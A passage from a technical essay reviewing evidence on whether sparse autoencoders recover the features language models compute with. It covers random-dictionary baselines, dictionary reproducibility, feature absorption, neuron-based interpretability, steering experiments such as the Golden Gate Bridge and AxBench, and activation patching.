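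| Dictionary | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The strictly frozen versions are much worse at reconstruction and clearly worse at editing. The researchers drew the directions of the frozen decoder in this table to match the spread of the model's real activations, so even this decoder is not completely random. With uniformly random directions, its explained variance falls from 0.57 to 0.43.

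The editing gap is larger than it looks, because an edit that does nothing should average about 0.5. It completely fails to change the country but perfectly preserves everything else. The trained dictionary scores 0.22 above that baseline, and the frozen decoder only 0.05 above it. The baseline also weakens the results from a later layer of Gemma 2 2B and from Llama 3 8B, where every dictionary, including the fully trained ones, scored between 0.48 and 0.54. The random dictionaries matched the trained ones there only because none of them could edit much.

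Korznikov and colleagues also tested the differences for statistical significance, using three runs of each dictionary. The fully trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons for explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing with one latent, and 20 of 30 for editing. With only three runs, a nonsignificant difference could easily be real. "Match" is therefore too strong for most of these results, although the probing scores are uncomfortably close.

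That leaves the soft-frozen decoder, which does match the trained SAE on editing and nearly matches it on interpretability. Its directions have more room to learn than "near random" suggests. A cosine of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by 37 degrees. If **u** is the random starting direction and **v** is any direction perpendicular to it, both of length 1, training can reach

$$\mathbf{d} = 0.8\,\mathbf{u} + 0.6\,\mathbf{v}$$

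Two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Training can therefore raise a latent's cosine with some useful direction from about 0.02 to at most about 0.6. The encoder has no such limit and can learn exactly when the latent should be active.

Korznikov and colleagues argue that the baseline can't have found the model's real features. They calculate that the chance that any of the 73,728 random starting directions lies within the allowed distance of a given feature is below 10⁻³¹⁵. That rules out a close match, but a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the feature may be enough to score well on these tests.

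They also tried stricter limits. With a minimum cosine of 0.95 to the random start, which lets each direction turn by at most 18 degrees, the probing score fell from 0.66 to 0.64 and the editing score from 0.73 to 0.68. They take this stability as further evidence that the tests can't confirm that features are learned. But a frozen decoder with the same kind of random start scored only 0.56 on editing, so most of the improvement over it comes from a small amount of learning. Even at 0.95, a direction can have a learned component of 0.31, about 15 times the typical cosine between random directions.

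They tried a soft limit because ordinary SAEs seemed to do something similar. After 5% of training, one SAE had an explained variance of 0.80, compared with 0.86 at the end, and most of its directions had barely moved. They suggest that SAEs mainly learn to choose well from a large set of nearly random directions, but they don't claim to have confirmed this.

This may partly describe an early stage of training, before the directions become much less random. According to *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, reconstruction converges long before dictionaries from different runs agree. In a small network trained on arithmetic, reconstruction stopped improving by about the 20th pass through the data, while agreement between dictionaries kept rising for more than 1,000 passes. For Pythia-410M, dictionaries with enough training agreed 4.3 to 4.7 times as closely as random ones.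 *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* reports that in short runs this agreement was within 1.5% of the random level, even when reconstruction appeared to have converged.

### What the scores can still support

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* narrowed its conclusion in a later version. In February 2026, it concluded that current SAEs "do not reliably decompose models' internal mechanisms". The later version describes the results as a critique of how researchers evaluate SAEs and "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

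The experiments better support the narrower conclusion, because Gemma was fully trained in every comparison and each baseline still learned something from its activations. If the model represents kindness in some way, a few of the 73,728 latents will probably correlate with it even when their weights are random. A good score from a random dictionary is therefore weak evidence about whether the model has features, but it means that the same score from a trained dictionary can't show that the dictionary has found them.

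At least one later paper has applied this standard to its own results. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) reports a way to use SAE latents to detect that a model has had further training. A random dictionary of the same size and sparsity detected it just as well, so the paper doesn't attribute the result to the trained SAE's features. However, the paper tested only one random dictionary, and interpreting what had changed still required the trained SAE.

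High average scores for how well descriptions fit the latents would also be weak evidence for Anthropic's claims about Claude 3 Sonnet, because a random network's latents might score well just by responding to particular words. A random network is much less likely to produce a latent like the one for the Golden Gate Bridge, which responds to the bridge's name in English and Greek and to photographs of it. Random weights preserve similarities that are already in the input, and an English phrase, its spelling in Greek letters and a photograph have almost none.

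## Whether the dictionary finds the units the model computes with

A latent can depend on what a model learned and still be the wrong unit for describing how the model works. Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher, illustrated this with an imaginary network that draws whatever animal someone asks for. Its first thirty layers encode the request as fifty numbers, such as furriness, size and tail length. The next thirty layers draw the picture from those numbers and have no variable for "giraffe".

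Suppose researchers train an SAE on the second half, using requests for far more than fifty kinds of animal. Bushnaq expects it to find latents for "giraffe" and "elephant", and a larger dictionary to add "fat giraffe", because the sparsity penalty in the loss function is lower for such latents than for latents that represent the separate properties. Say the fifty properties lie along perpendicular directions and a giraffe has each of them at strength 1. Fifty property latents can reconstruct the giraffe exactly with values that add up to 50. A single latent pointing directly at the giraffe can do the same with a value of √50, or about 7, so its sparsity penalty is about a seventh as large.

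The giraffe latent would do well on most of the tests described so far. It would respond to requests in any language, a random network would be unlikely to have it, and amplifying it would produce giraffes. But it would misrepresent the network. With suitable values for the fifty numbers, the network draws a unicorn even if its training included none, and we would have no reason to expect this from a list of animals.

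Language models are probably less prone to this problem than the drawing network, because they do many different things but only a few at a time. A model doesn't use a variable for an animal's height while completing a computer program, so even a property that every animal has is rare across all text. The dictionary also has to cover every other subject, so it may not have room for a thousand animals when fifty properties could describe them, although this protection weakens as dictionaries grow.

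### The strong feature hypothesis

Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind giving a personal view, has questioned the assumption behind cataloguing latents, which Smith calls the strong feature hypothesis. It combines the strong linear representation hypothesis with the assumption that each direction has one meaning that a person could recognise on its own. If this were true, a long enough list of features would completely describe the model. Smith thinks there is good evidence for weaker versions of the hypothesis, but that the strong version is probably false.

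One reason is that a variable can have a clear role without a clear meaning. A program that repeats a step ten times keeps a counter, and the counter may correspond to nothing in the program's input or output. A researcher who tried to label such a variable from the passages where it is active would fail.

Some knowledge may not be represented by any variable. Smith borrows an argument for this from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. We would expect a chess player to represent the board internally, but the rule for how knights move could be built into the way the player chooses moves, without being represented separately. A complete catalogue of the player's features would then omit part of what the player knows about chess.

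It is also unclear when a catalogue of features would be complete. "Dog" seems like a simple concept, but so does "greyhound", and a large enough SAE could have a separate latent for every passage in its training data. Finding more latents therefore does not always bring us closer to the variables the model computes with.

### Recovering known features

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features to check a dictionary against. Korznikov and colleagues, whose partly random dictionaries did so well on real activations, also tested SAEs on artificial activations whose true features they knew. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each activation by adding up about 20 of them. They then trained four kinds of SAE on these activations, each with 3,200 latents and about 20 active at a time, to match the data.

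In the first version, all the features were equally common. TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three designs (BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka) recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 true directions had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8.

The second version was more realistic because some features were much more common than others. The most common appeared in about 6% of activations and the rarest in about one in 300,000. All four designs explained 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered only 7% to 9%. Almost all the features the SAEs found were among the most common.

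An SAE can reconstruct activations well without recovering the model's true features, because it picks a different set of about 20 directions for each activation. In 100 dimensions, 20 fixed directions would capture a fifth of the variance of evenly spread data. Choosing the best 20 from thousands for each activation captures much more, even if none of them is a true feature.

The recovery figures are less bad than they look, though, because some features occur much more often than others. The most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all occurrences, and the most common 43% for about 99%. The weaker designs may therefore have found the features behind roughly half of the occurrences in the data.

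The artificial space was also very crowded. The formula from Garg, Kleinberg and Peng suggests that recovering 20 active features out of 3,200 takes about 20 × log(160), or 100 dimensions, up to an unknown constant. TopK succeeded in the first version, so recovery was possible, but features in real models may be less crowded. Still, a dictionary can explain 71% of the variance and miss over 90% of the features, and the dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet were only reported to explain at least 65%.

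### When sparsity gives a unique answer

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) prove that the sparsest description of the data is unique when the activations are exact sums of at most *K* directions, which they call atoms, out of a total of *M*. They also assume that the atoms are spread out enough that different sparse sums never coincide, and that the inputs cover every combination of *K* atoms at a wide enough range of strengths.

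Under these conditions, any equally well-behaved dictionary that has the same *M* and *K* and reproduces every activation must be the same dictionary, apart from the order of its entries. No such dictionary can describe every input with fewer than *K* latents. A dictionary with fewer than *M* latents must sometimes use at least 2*K* of them at once.

Peng and colleagues explain the idea by imagining someone who sees a tree by a sidewalk every day and uses one invented word, "sidewalktree", for both. The word is efficient until the person needs to describe a tree standing alone, which takes two words, "sidewalktree" and "nosidewalk". Separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" work better once all the combinations occur.

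This pressure disappears if some combinations never occur. If people only request animals from a fixed list, the fifty properties don't vary freely, so the drawing network doesn't meet the theorem's conditions. In the extreme case, some features always occur together, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that reconstruction alone can't reliably separate them.

Hierarchies cause a subtler problem. Suppose that "dog" is active only when "pet" is, and that a passage about a dog has the activation **p** + 2**d**, where **p** is the direction for "pet" and **d** the direction for "dog". We can write the same activation as

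$$\mathbf{p} + 2\mathbf{d} = 2\mathbf{p} + 2\,(\mathbf{d} - 0.5\,\mathbf{p})$$

Both versions use two latents, which can be active on exactly the same passages in each version. Only the direction for "dog" differs, so the passages that activate the latent do not show which direction the model uses. Adding the "dog" direction to an unrelated activation also subtracts some "pet" in one version but not in the other.

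Real SAEs are further from the theorem's assumptions, because they reconstruct activations only approximately and researchers have to guess *M* and *K*. So we should check whether dictionaries agree in practice.

### Different starting points

Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. They found the best one-to-one pairing between the two dictionaries twice, once using encoder weights and once using decoder directions. They counted a pair of features as shared if it appeared in both pairings and had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

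Two dictionaries with 131,000 latents each, trained on one layer of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features. Two dictionaries with about 32,000 latents each, trained on Pythia 160M, shared 42%. The overlap was smaller for larger dictionaries and increased with longer training.

Each SAE may find a different sample of a larger set of real features, but some features seem to be easier to find than others. If every feature in Pythia had the same 42% chance of appearing in another dictionary, only about 1% of latents would be missing from all eight of the other dictionaries Paulo and Belrose trained (0.58⁸ ≈ 0.013). About 35% of latents were missing from all eight. Many latents are either very hard to find again or specific to one training run.

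A latent that appears in only one run can still be interpretable. One of the unmatched latents responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87. Its partner in the other dictionary had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 with it. So a dictionary can lack an interpretable latent just because of its initial weights.

Agreement between SAEs doesn't prove that they are correct either. On GPT-2, ReLU SAEs trained with a sparsity penalty agreed with each other more than TopK SAEs did. Yet TopK did best of the four designs tested on the artificial data, though ReLU wasn't one of them. SAEs can also agree because they share a bias. For example, every SAE trained on the drawing network might well find the giraffe.

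### Different sizes, splitting and absorption

Dictionary size changes the latents too. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs of different sizes by moving latents from a larger one into a smaller one. Some latents improved the smaller SAE's reconstruction, so they added information it lacked. For example, a GPT-2 dictionary with 1,536 latents had one for "make sure", but the closest latents in a dictionary half that size had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with it.

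Other latents made reconstruction worse unless the researchers first removed similar ones from the smaller SAE. Many of these were narrower versions of a broad latent, which researchers call feature splitting. But some resembled several of the smaller SAE's latents, as if the larger SAE had combined them. Leask and colleagues show how this could happen using the example of objects that come in three colours and three shapes. A small SAE might learn six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape, while a larger SAE might learn nine, one for each combination, such as "blue square". The nine are sparser because representing an object uses one latent instead of two.

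Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second SAE on the decoder directions of a GPT-2 dictionary with 49,152 latents. This "meta-SAE" represented each direction using about 4 of its 2,304 latents. It broke a latent for Albert Einstein into parts for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. When GPT-4o-mini was given only descriptions of the parts, it picked the original latent from five options 73% of the time.

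The Einstein latent therefore isn't an indivisible unit of meaning. But the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, and the rest might include something specific to Einstein. Even a perfect decomposition wouldn't rule out that the model uses the combination as a single variable.

Absorption happens when a specific latent activates in place of a general one on some of the inputs where the general one should activate. Peng and colleagues give an example from Google's gemini-embedding-2 model, using words that begin with "a". The table shows how often the latent for "begins with a" was active on words with four different beginnings.

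| Latents in the dictionary | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

The dictionary with 2,048 latents also has separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as". The direction of its "ab" latent is roughly 0.85 times the largest dictionary's "ab" direction plus 0.36 times that dictionary's "a" direction. So the model's activation for "absent" still contains the information that the word begins with "a", but the SAE has moved that information into the "ab" latent.

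The SAEs in this experiment allowed only a fixed number of active latents, so using one latent instead of two left room for another.

A researcher who saw only the middle dictionary might conclude that the model has no general representation of words beginning with "a", or might remove the "a" latent and be surprised that the model could still recognise most of these words. The largest dictionary has the general latent again. The drop in the middle also disappeared when Peng and colleagues let the smaller SAEs use as many latents at a time as the largest ones, which suggests that too strict a limit on active latents caused the drop.

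Absorption may also explain some of the neighbourhoods in Claude 3 Sonnet's dictionary. Peng and colleagues suggest that the latents for the Golden Gate Bridge, Alcatraz and the Presidio point in similar directions because each contains some of a more general direction for the San Francisco area. They predict that the similarities would shrink in an SAE with enough latents and a loose enough limit on how many are active. For the latents for two-letter beginnings in the Gemini model, the median cosine similarity fell from 0.144 with 32,000 latents to 0.008 with 131,000. If the same is true of places, part of the "conceptual map" would disappear in a better dictionary for the same model.

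### Evidence for stable features

The strongest evidence that SAEs converge on something also comes from Peng and colleagues. They prove that, under suitable conditions, an SAE with too few latents to represent every atom will recover the most common ones, and that larger SAEs will recover these and more. The guarantee is weak because, if the frequency of atoms falls with the square of their rank, the number of atoms guaranteed to be recovered grows only with the square root of the dictionary's size. For 131,072 latents, that is about 360 atoms, up to a constant factor. In their simulations, SAEs recovered a much larger share.

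This theory would explain why the SAEs recovered mostly the common features in artificial data. It also predicts that many latents in a small dictionary should reappear in every larger one. Peng and colleagues tested this with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents for gemini-embedding-2 and Nvidia's llama-embed-nemotron-8b. In the 4,096-latent dictionaries, about 73% of the directions for Gemini and 69% for the Nvidia model had a match in all five larger dictionaries, again with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. When the researchers matched latents by when they were active, the figures were 60% and 66%.

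Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their directions. For comparison, principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the data vary most, gave a median overlap of 1% between collections and a maximum of 15%. So similar data alone doesn't explain the overlap between dictionaries.

The difference between these results and those of Leask and colleagues may come from how each group changed dictionary size. Leask and colleagues' GPT-2 dictionaries grew from 768 to 98,304 latents, while the average number active at once stayed between 35 and 44. Peng and colleagues raised the limit on active latents from 32 to 128 as their dictionaries grew. On their theory, too low a limit forces an SAE to combine atoms, so larger dictionaries with a higher limit might have split "Einstein" into its parts.

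However, both of their models are embedding models, which turn a whole text into one list of numbers for comparison with other texts. The experiments studied that final list. A language model's later layers compute with the activations from earlier ones, but no later layers use the final embedding. Stable latents in an embedding are therefore evidence about how the model's output is organised, but little evidence about which variables the model used to compute it. Peng and colleagues suggest residual streams as a natural next test.

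Stability also doesn't answer Bushnaq's objection. "Giraffe" could reappear in every larger dictionary because it is one of the most common sparse patterns in the drawing network's activations. The uniqueness theorem assumes that activations are sums of atoms, but it doesn't show that a later layer uses each atom as a variable.

### Probes, neurons and descriptions in words

Kantamneni and colleagues reported in 2025 that probes trained with labels on the full activations usually detected concepts at least as well as classifiers that used SAE latents. This makes SAEs less attractive as detectors, but it is weaker evidence about which variables the model computes with, because a probe can pick up information that later layers ignore. An SAE can also turn up concepts that nobody thought to look for, which a probe can't do because researchers must choose its concept in advance.

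Neurons are better candidates for units of computation, since the MLP applies its non-linear step to each neuron separately. Researchers largely gave up on them because so many seemed polysemantic. Several publications in October and November 2026 argued that they gave up too soon.

In the Goodfire essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that unrelated concepts rarely share a neuron, and that what looks like an arbitrary mixture often grew from one concept in steps. For example, one neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata counted each neuron's positive and negative activity as separate cases and estimated that roughly 90% of cases had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. These estimates depend on what counts as one job and how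 much weight weak activity is given.

A more systematic study from the same company, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), supports part of this. Removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Most of the neurons studied had a single role or one that mattered far more than the others.

They also had AI agents write a description of each neuron. Given the description, another model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. That test is fairly easy, since a word detector would pass it. In a harder test, they removed a neuron and replaced its strong activations with values predicted from the description. This reversed 73% of the damage that replacing strong activations could reverse. That figure measures whether the description captures what the neuron contributes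 to the model's computation, which an ordinary interpretability score does not.

The results may depend on the texts used in the tests. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) suggests repeating the tests on gibberish, malicious prompts and new patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself. The new patterns would be especially relevant to whether the model has a world model, because memorised associations would help little with them.

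*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what neurons add to the residual stream as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B promotes the word "John" in answers about the password cracker John the Ripper and in answers about the author of the fourth Gospel. Its inputs mix computer security with the Bible, and an automated description of them didn't mention "John", but its output has a single, simple function. In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

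Facts are harder to locate. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, though those neurons generally represented related concepts. So a neuron with a clear meaning may be only a small part of what the model uses to represent a fact. Their companion work, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), found that neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search did, but usually less well than probes, which are classifiers trained on labelled examples.

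*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced natural-language autoencoders, which describe activations in ordinary language without labelled examples or a fixed list of units. A sentence can express relations that a list of latents can't, such as a bridge being in San Francisco. But a system that writes fluent sentences has already learned how bridges and cities are related, and could add the relation when it writes the description. Researchers would need to check that the relation came from the activation.

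### How several decompositions could be right

Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that models compress features by overlapping them in the residual stream but not in the neurons. Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 neurons across its 32 layers, and all of them write to a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions, so the stream needs compression much more than the neurons do. Overlap among the neurons would also create too much interference in the computation. If this is right, neurons could be the natural units for a step of computation, while something like an SAE dictionary would still be useful for describing the information that passes between steps.

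Two decompositions of the same activation can also both be right. Suppose a language model represents an elephant as a sum of directions for properties such as large, grey and heavy. One later component uses only the size, to compute whether the animal would fit in a car. Another uses the whole combination to retrieve the fact that elephants live in Africa and Asia. The model then uses both "large" and "elephant" as variables. But an SAE has to write the activation as a sum, and including both the elephant latent and the property latents would count the same content twice. If the dictionary leaves out either, it omits something the model uses. For this reason, Bushnaq has argued that the features a model computes with need not form a dictionary.

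On this view, a latent can match a variable in one computation and be irrelevant to another, so researchers should specify which computation they mean. Several dictionaries could then be useful, though some would be better than others. In the drawing network, the giraffe dictionary and the property dictionary reconstruct the same activations, but only the property dictionary lets us predict what will happen if we lengthen only the tail.

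Evidence for a structured world model should also hold when the dictionary changes. The closeness of the latents for Alcatraz and the Golden Gate Bridge may not hold if it depends on how many latents the SAE can use at once. The curve that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to count characters is stronger evidence, because researchers could also find it without the latents.

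## Steering and ablating single features

A dictionary that changes with its size and starting weights may still contain directions that the language model uses. To check, researchers change one latent while the model is running and see how this affects the output.

### The argument from downstream effects

Bricken and colleagues made the best case for evidence from steering and ablation. An SAE is trained without any information about what the rest of the model does with the activations. So if a latent responds to Arabic script and its direction also makes Arabic characters more likely in the output, the SAE's training can't explain that match. The match must be a fact about the model, whereas the latent's neat response to Arabic script alone might be due to the training text.

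The simplest way to look for such a match is to multiply a latent's direction by the model's output weights, which scores each token by how much the latent raises or lowers its probability. For the Arabic-script latent, most tokens scored near zero, and a small separate group, apparently Arabic characters and pieces of them, scored much higher. For a latent that responds to DNA sequences, the top tokens were all combinations of base letters, such as "AGT" and "GCC".

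These scores could overstate the latent's importance. It might be active only where something else has already made Arabic characters very unlikely, for example. So the researchers also changed the latent during a run. Setting latent *i* to a value α turns the activation **x** into

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + (\alpha - f_i(\mathbf{x}))\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

and leaves everything else in place, including whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct. With α = 0, this is ablation. Fixing α at some other value is called pinning or clamping, and it is one form of steering.

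Ablating the Arabic-script latent worsened predictions of Arabic text more where the latent had been more active. Predictions improved only for punctuation that Arabic shares with other scripts. The researchers also gave the model the numbers from 1 to 10, which have an obvious continuation, and pinned the latent at the highest value they had observed. The model then continued in Arabic script. A second model, trained from a different random starting point, had a latent whose activity correlated with this one's at 0.91, and ablating it had similar effects.

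This is strong evidence that the model uses the direction, but the model had only one layer, so a latent's effect on the output was close to a simple sum. A latent can also pass all these tests while tracking only a string of letters. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, describe a latent in Llama 3.1 8B that was automatically labeled "references to coffee" but also responds to "coffin". When they turned it down strongly and gave the model a sentence about five people lowering something at a funeral, the model used words like "casket" instead of "coffin". The latent's effect matches what activates it, but both concern the letters "coff". The model still represented the idea of a coffin, and the latent affected only the choice of word.

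### The Golden Gate Bridge experiment

Templeton and colleagues tried the same thing in Claude 3 Sonnet. They fixed the bridge latent at ten times its maximum value, on a prompt where it was normally inactive, and the model identified itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. Fixing the latent for transport infrastructure at five times its maximum had a milder effect. When asked for the best way to get to a grocery store down the street, the model normally suggested walking, but with the latent fixed it suggested walking across the bridge.

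The researchers had labelled both latents from the passages that activate them, and the labels correctly predicted what would happen in a quite different situation. That is hard to explain if the labels are just a convenient way to describe the training text.

The model's shift to talking about the bridge is much easier to explain without a world model. When a latent is inactive, clamping it just adds a multiple of its direction to the activation. Adding any direction that makes words about the bridge much more likely would tend to turn the conversation to the bridge, whatever the question was.

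Two networks could each have a direction for the same bridge but use it differently. In the first, the direction raises the probability of a list of words that often occur in passages about the bridge. In the second, it gives access to stored facts about where the bridge is and what it connects. Turning the direction up would make both networks write about the bridge, and ablating it would make both worse at predicting text about the bridge. So these experiments support the claim that a direction influences whether a model writes about a topic, but they can't show how the model relates that topic to others.

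The strength of the intervention is another problem. Later layers would not normally receive a bridge signal ten times stronger than any in the sample, so their response may not show what the direction does at ordinary strengths. Ablation is better in this respect because it removes only what the latent was contributing.

Some less famous experiments on the same model are better evidence. When Templeton and colleagues turned up the latent for errors in code on a correct program, the model invented an error message, which a push towards the topic of bugs could explain. But when they gave the latent a large negative value on a program with a bug, the model predicted what the program would have produced without the bug. To do that, it had to work out the result of a corrected program that wasn't in the prompt. Turning up the latent for addition also made the model treat code that does something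 else as if it did addition.

In these cases, the latent works more like a switch for a computation than like a preference for certain words. But there are only a few demonstrations, and one of them, in which the model rewrote the faulty code, depended on details of the prompt. They also show the effect of only one latent at a time, so they don't reveal the structure of the computation it controls.

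### How reliably steering works

Ronge and colleagues tested whether such results carry over to Llama 3.1 8B, using published SAEs with about 32,000 latents for each of its 32 layers. Their basic replication succeeded. A coffee latent in layer 18 responded to coffee in English, German and Japanese. The model normally completed "My favorite drink is" with a margarita, but with a steering coefficient of 2 it completed the sentence with coffee. (These coefficients multiply the latent's direction, so they aren't comparable with Anthropic's multiples of the maximum activation.) A coefficient of −2 stopped the model from mentioning coffee in a sentence about a Swedish breakfast.

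Other latents behaved less predictably:

| Label of the latent | Normal answer | Answers with steering |
|---|---|---|
| Tennis and related terms | Baseball | Soccer at 1, tennis at 2 |
| Effects of coffee on health | Margarita | Coffee at 5, hot tea first at 6 and 8 |
| Pigeons and airborne topics | Hummingbird | American robin at 2, 5 and 10 |

At 8, the coffee-and-health latent also began to damage the model's grammar. Steering worked best in the middle layers. In early layers it tended to make the output chaotic, and in late layers it had little effect.

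Ronge and colleagues chose these examples to warn against generalising from successes, and don't claim they are representative. They show one short continuation for each setting, sampled with a fixed random seed. If "soccer" was already almost as likely as "baseball", a small change could have switched the word even if the latent had little to do with soccer. The robin is harder to explain this way, since it appeared at all three strengths. The latent's label may be wrong, or the direction may represent something broader than pigeons.

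They also mention an Anthropic study in which steering 29 latents at moderate strengths barely reduced the model's score on a general knowledge test. As they point out, this doesn't show that the steering worked, because steering a latent that had no effect would also leave the score unchanged.

### Directions found by other methods

If the SAE had found the directions the model uses for its concepts, we might expect them to steer the model better than directions found by cruder methods. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared about a dozen methods on Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. They took 500 concepts for each of four layers from the published labels of SAE latents. For each concept, they had a language model write 72 examples that expressed it, and paired these with 72 that didn't.

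One of the simplest methods, difference-in-means, averages the activations over each set and subtracts one average from the other:

$$\mathbf{w} = \text{mean}(\mathbf{x} \mid \text{concept present}) - \text{mean}(\mathbf{x} \mid \text{concept absent})$$

To test steering, the researchers gave the model ordinary instructions while steering it towards a concept. A language model gave each response three ratings from 0 to 2, for how well it included the concept, followed the instruction and read as fluent English. The overall score is their harmonic mean, so a response that ignores the instruction gets 0 however often it mentions the concept. The researchers also measured how well each method detects a concept in text, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

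| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of further training | not tested | 0.62 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tasks | 0.94 | 0.54 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| SAE latent, chosen by its label | 0.70 | 0.17 |
| SAE latent, chosen with the labelled examples | 0.92 | 0.16 |
| Linear probe | 0.94 | 0.10 |
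| Word counts | 0.91 | not applicable |

Prompting worked best by a wide margin, but that has little bearing on what the latents represent. Developers train these models to follow instructions, so a written request ought to work better than changing the activations. Difference-in-means is a more relevant comparison. A direction computed from 144 examples steered somewhat better than the SAE's latents, so successful steering doesn't show that the SAE's direction is the one the model uses. Several overlapping directions can push the output towards the same topic.

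The linear probe detected concepts about as well as any other method but was worse at steering than the SAE. A direction that researchers can use to read information may have little effect when they add more of it to the model's activations. Choosing latents with the labelled examples also greatly improved detection but did not improve steering.

For every method, stronger steering made the model worse at following instructions. In the earlier layers, it eventually also reduced how much of the concept appeared in the response. These results support the worry about clamping a latent at ten times its maximum.

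Some of the SAEs' poor performance may be due to bad labels. Wu and colleagues acknowledged that the automatic labels they used often describe individual tokens and miss more abstract concepts. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, therefore labelled latents using the topic tags, such as "baseball", that users add to their questions on the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. They looked for latents that were active on posts with a given tag and inactive on the rest, kept the 50 best matches after some filtering, and tuned the steering strength for each one.

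With these labels, SAE steering on the larger Gemma model came close to the LoRA score from AxBench but stayed below prompting. One filter removed latents whose directions seemed to have little relevant effect on the output. Leaving it out made only a modest difference, so latents chosen only by what activates them usually had matching effects. This is good evidence for the argument from downstream effects, in a much larger model than the one Bricken and colleagues studied, but it covers the best matches in dictionaries of 131,000 latents rather than typical latents. Jørgensen and Hansen also describe steering as "controlled damage", which makes it less useful in products than in research.

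### Latents that track grammar without affecting it

A latent can also match something the model must keep track of, yet have no effect. In *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, Menon, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) trained very small, two-layer networks on artificial languages whose rules they knew completely. One language consists of arithmetic expressions in which each operator comes before its operands.

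A network writing such an expression has to track how many parts are still missing. This number starts at 1. An operator that takes two arguments raises it by 1, one that takes three raises it by 2, and a digit lowers it by 1. For instance, a two-argument operator raises the number to 2, and two digits then lower it to 0, which completes the expression. More than 99% of the network's expressions were valid, so it must have had some way of tracking this number.

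Menon and colleagues found a latent that was active exactly when the count was 1. If the network relied on this latent, turning it up should make the network stop after one more part. They gave the network unfinished expressions that needed 4, 1, 2 and 8 more parts, and fixed the latent at its maximum, at zero and at minus its maximum. The network produced the correct number of parts every time. In a network trained on a simple fragment of English, changing a latent for adjectives likewise had essentially no effect on how many adjectives the network wrote or on whether its sentences were grammatical.

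The first network may still have a counter. The SAE was between the two layers, so the second layer may have recomputed the count from the tokens. The count may also lie along several directions, in which case changing one latent leaves the correct value in the others. Ablation in larger models can fail in a similar way, because normally inactive parts of the network sometimes take over when researchers remove another part.

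The bridge experiment had a dramatic effect that doesn't require any structure, whereas the counter experiment's test on a single latent missed some structure that the network almost certainly tracks. Menon and colleagues suggest adding a term to the SAE's training that rewards latents for having effects. In their small networks, this often produced latents that influenced the output in an interpretable way.

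### When a patch creates the variable it seems to find

Interchange interventions, also known as activation patching, avoid extreme values because they insert values from real runs. For example, we can record a component's activation on A, "The Eiffel Tower is in", and insert it while the model runs on B, "The Colosseum is in". If the model now answers "Paris", the component seems to matter for the location. To test a single direction **v** of length 1, we copy only the part of the activation that lies along it:

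$$\mathbf{x}_B' = \mathbf{x}_B + (\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{x}_A - \mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{x}_B)\,\mathbf{v}$$

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that intervening on a direction can change a model's answer even if that direction plays no part in the model's normal answer. For example, a component might hold just two numbers. The first is 1 for the Eiffel Tower and −1 for the Colosseum, but later layers ignore it. The second is 0 for both, although a positive value would make the model answer "Paris". In a normal run, the component contributes nothing, and the answer comes from elsewhere in the model.

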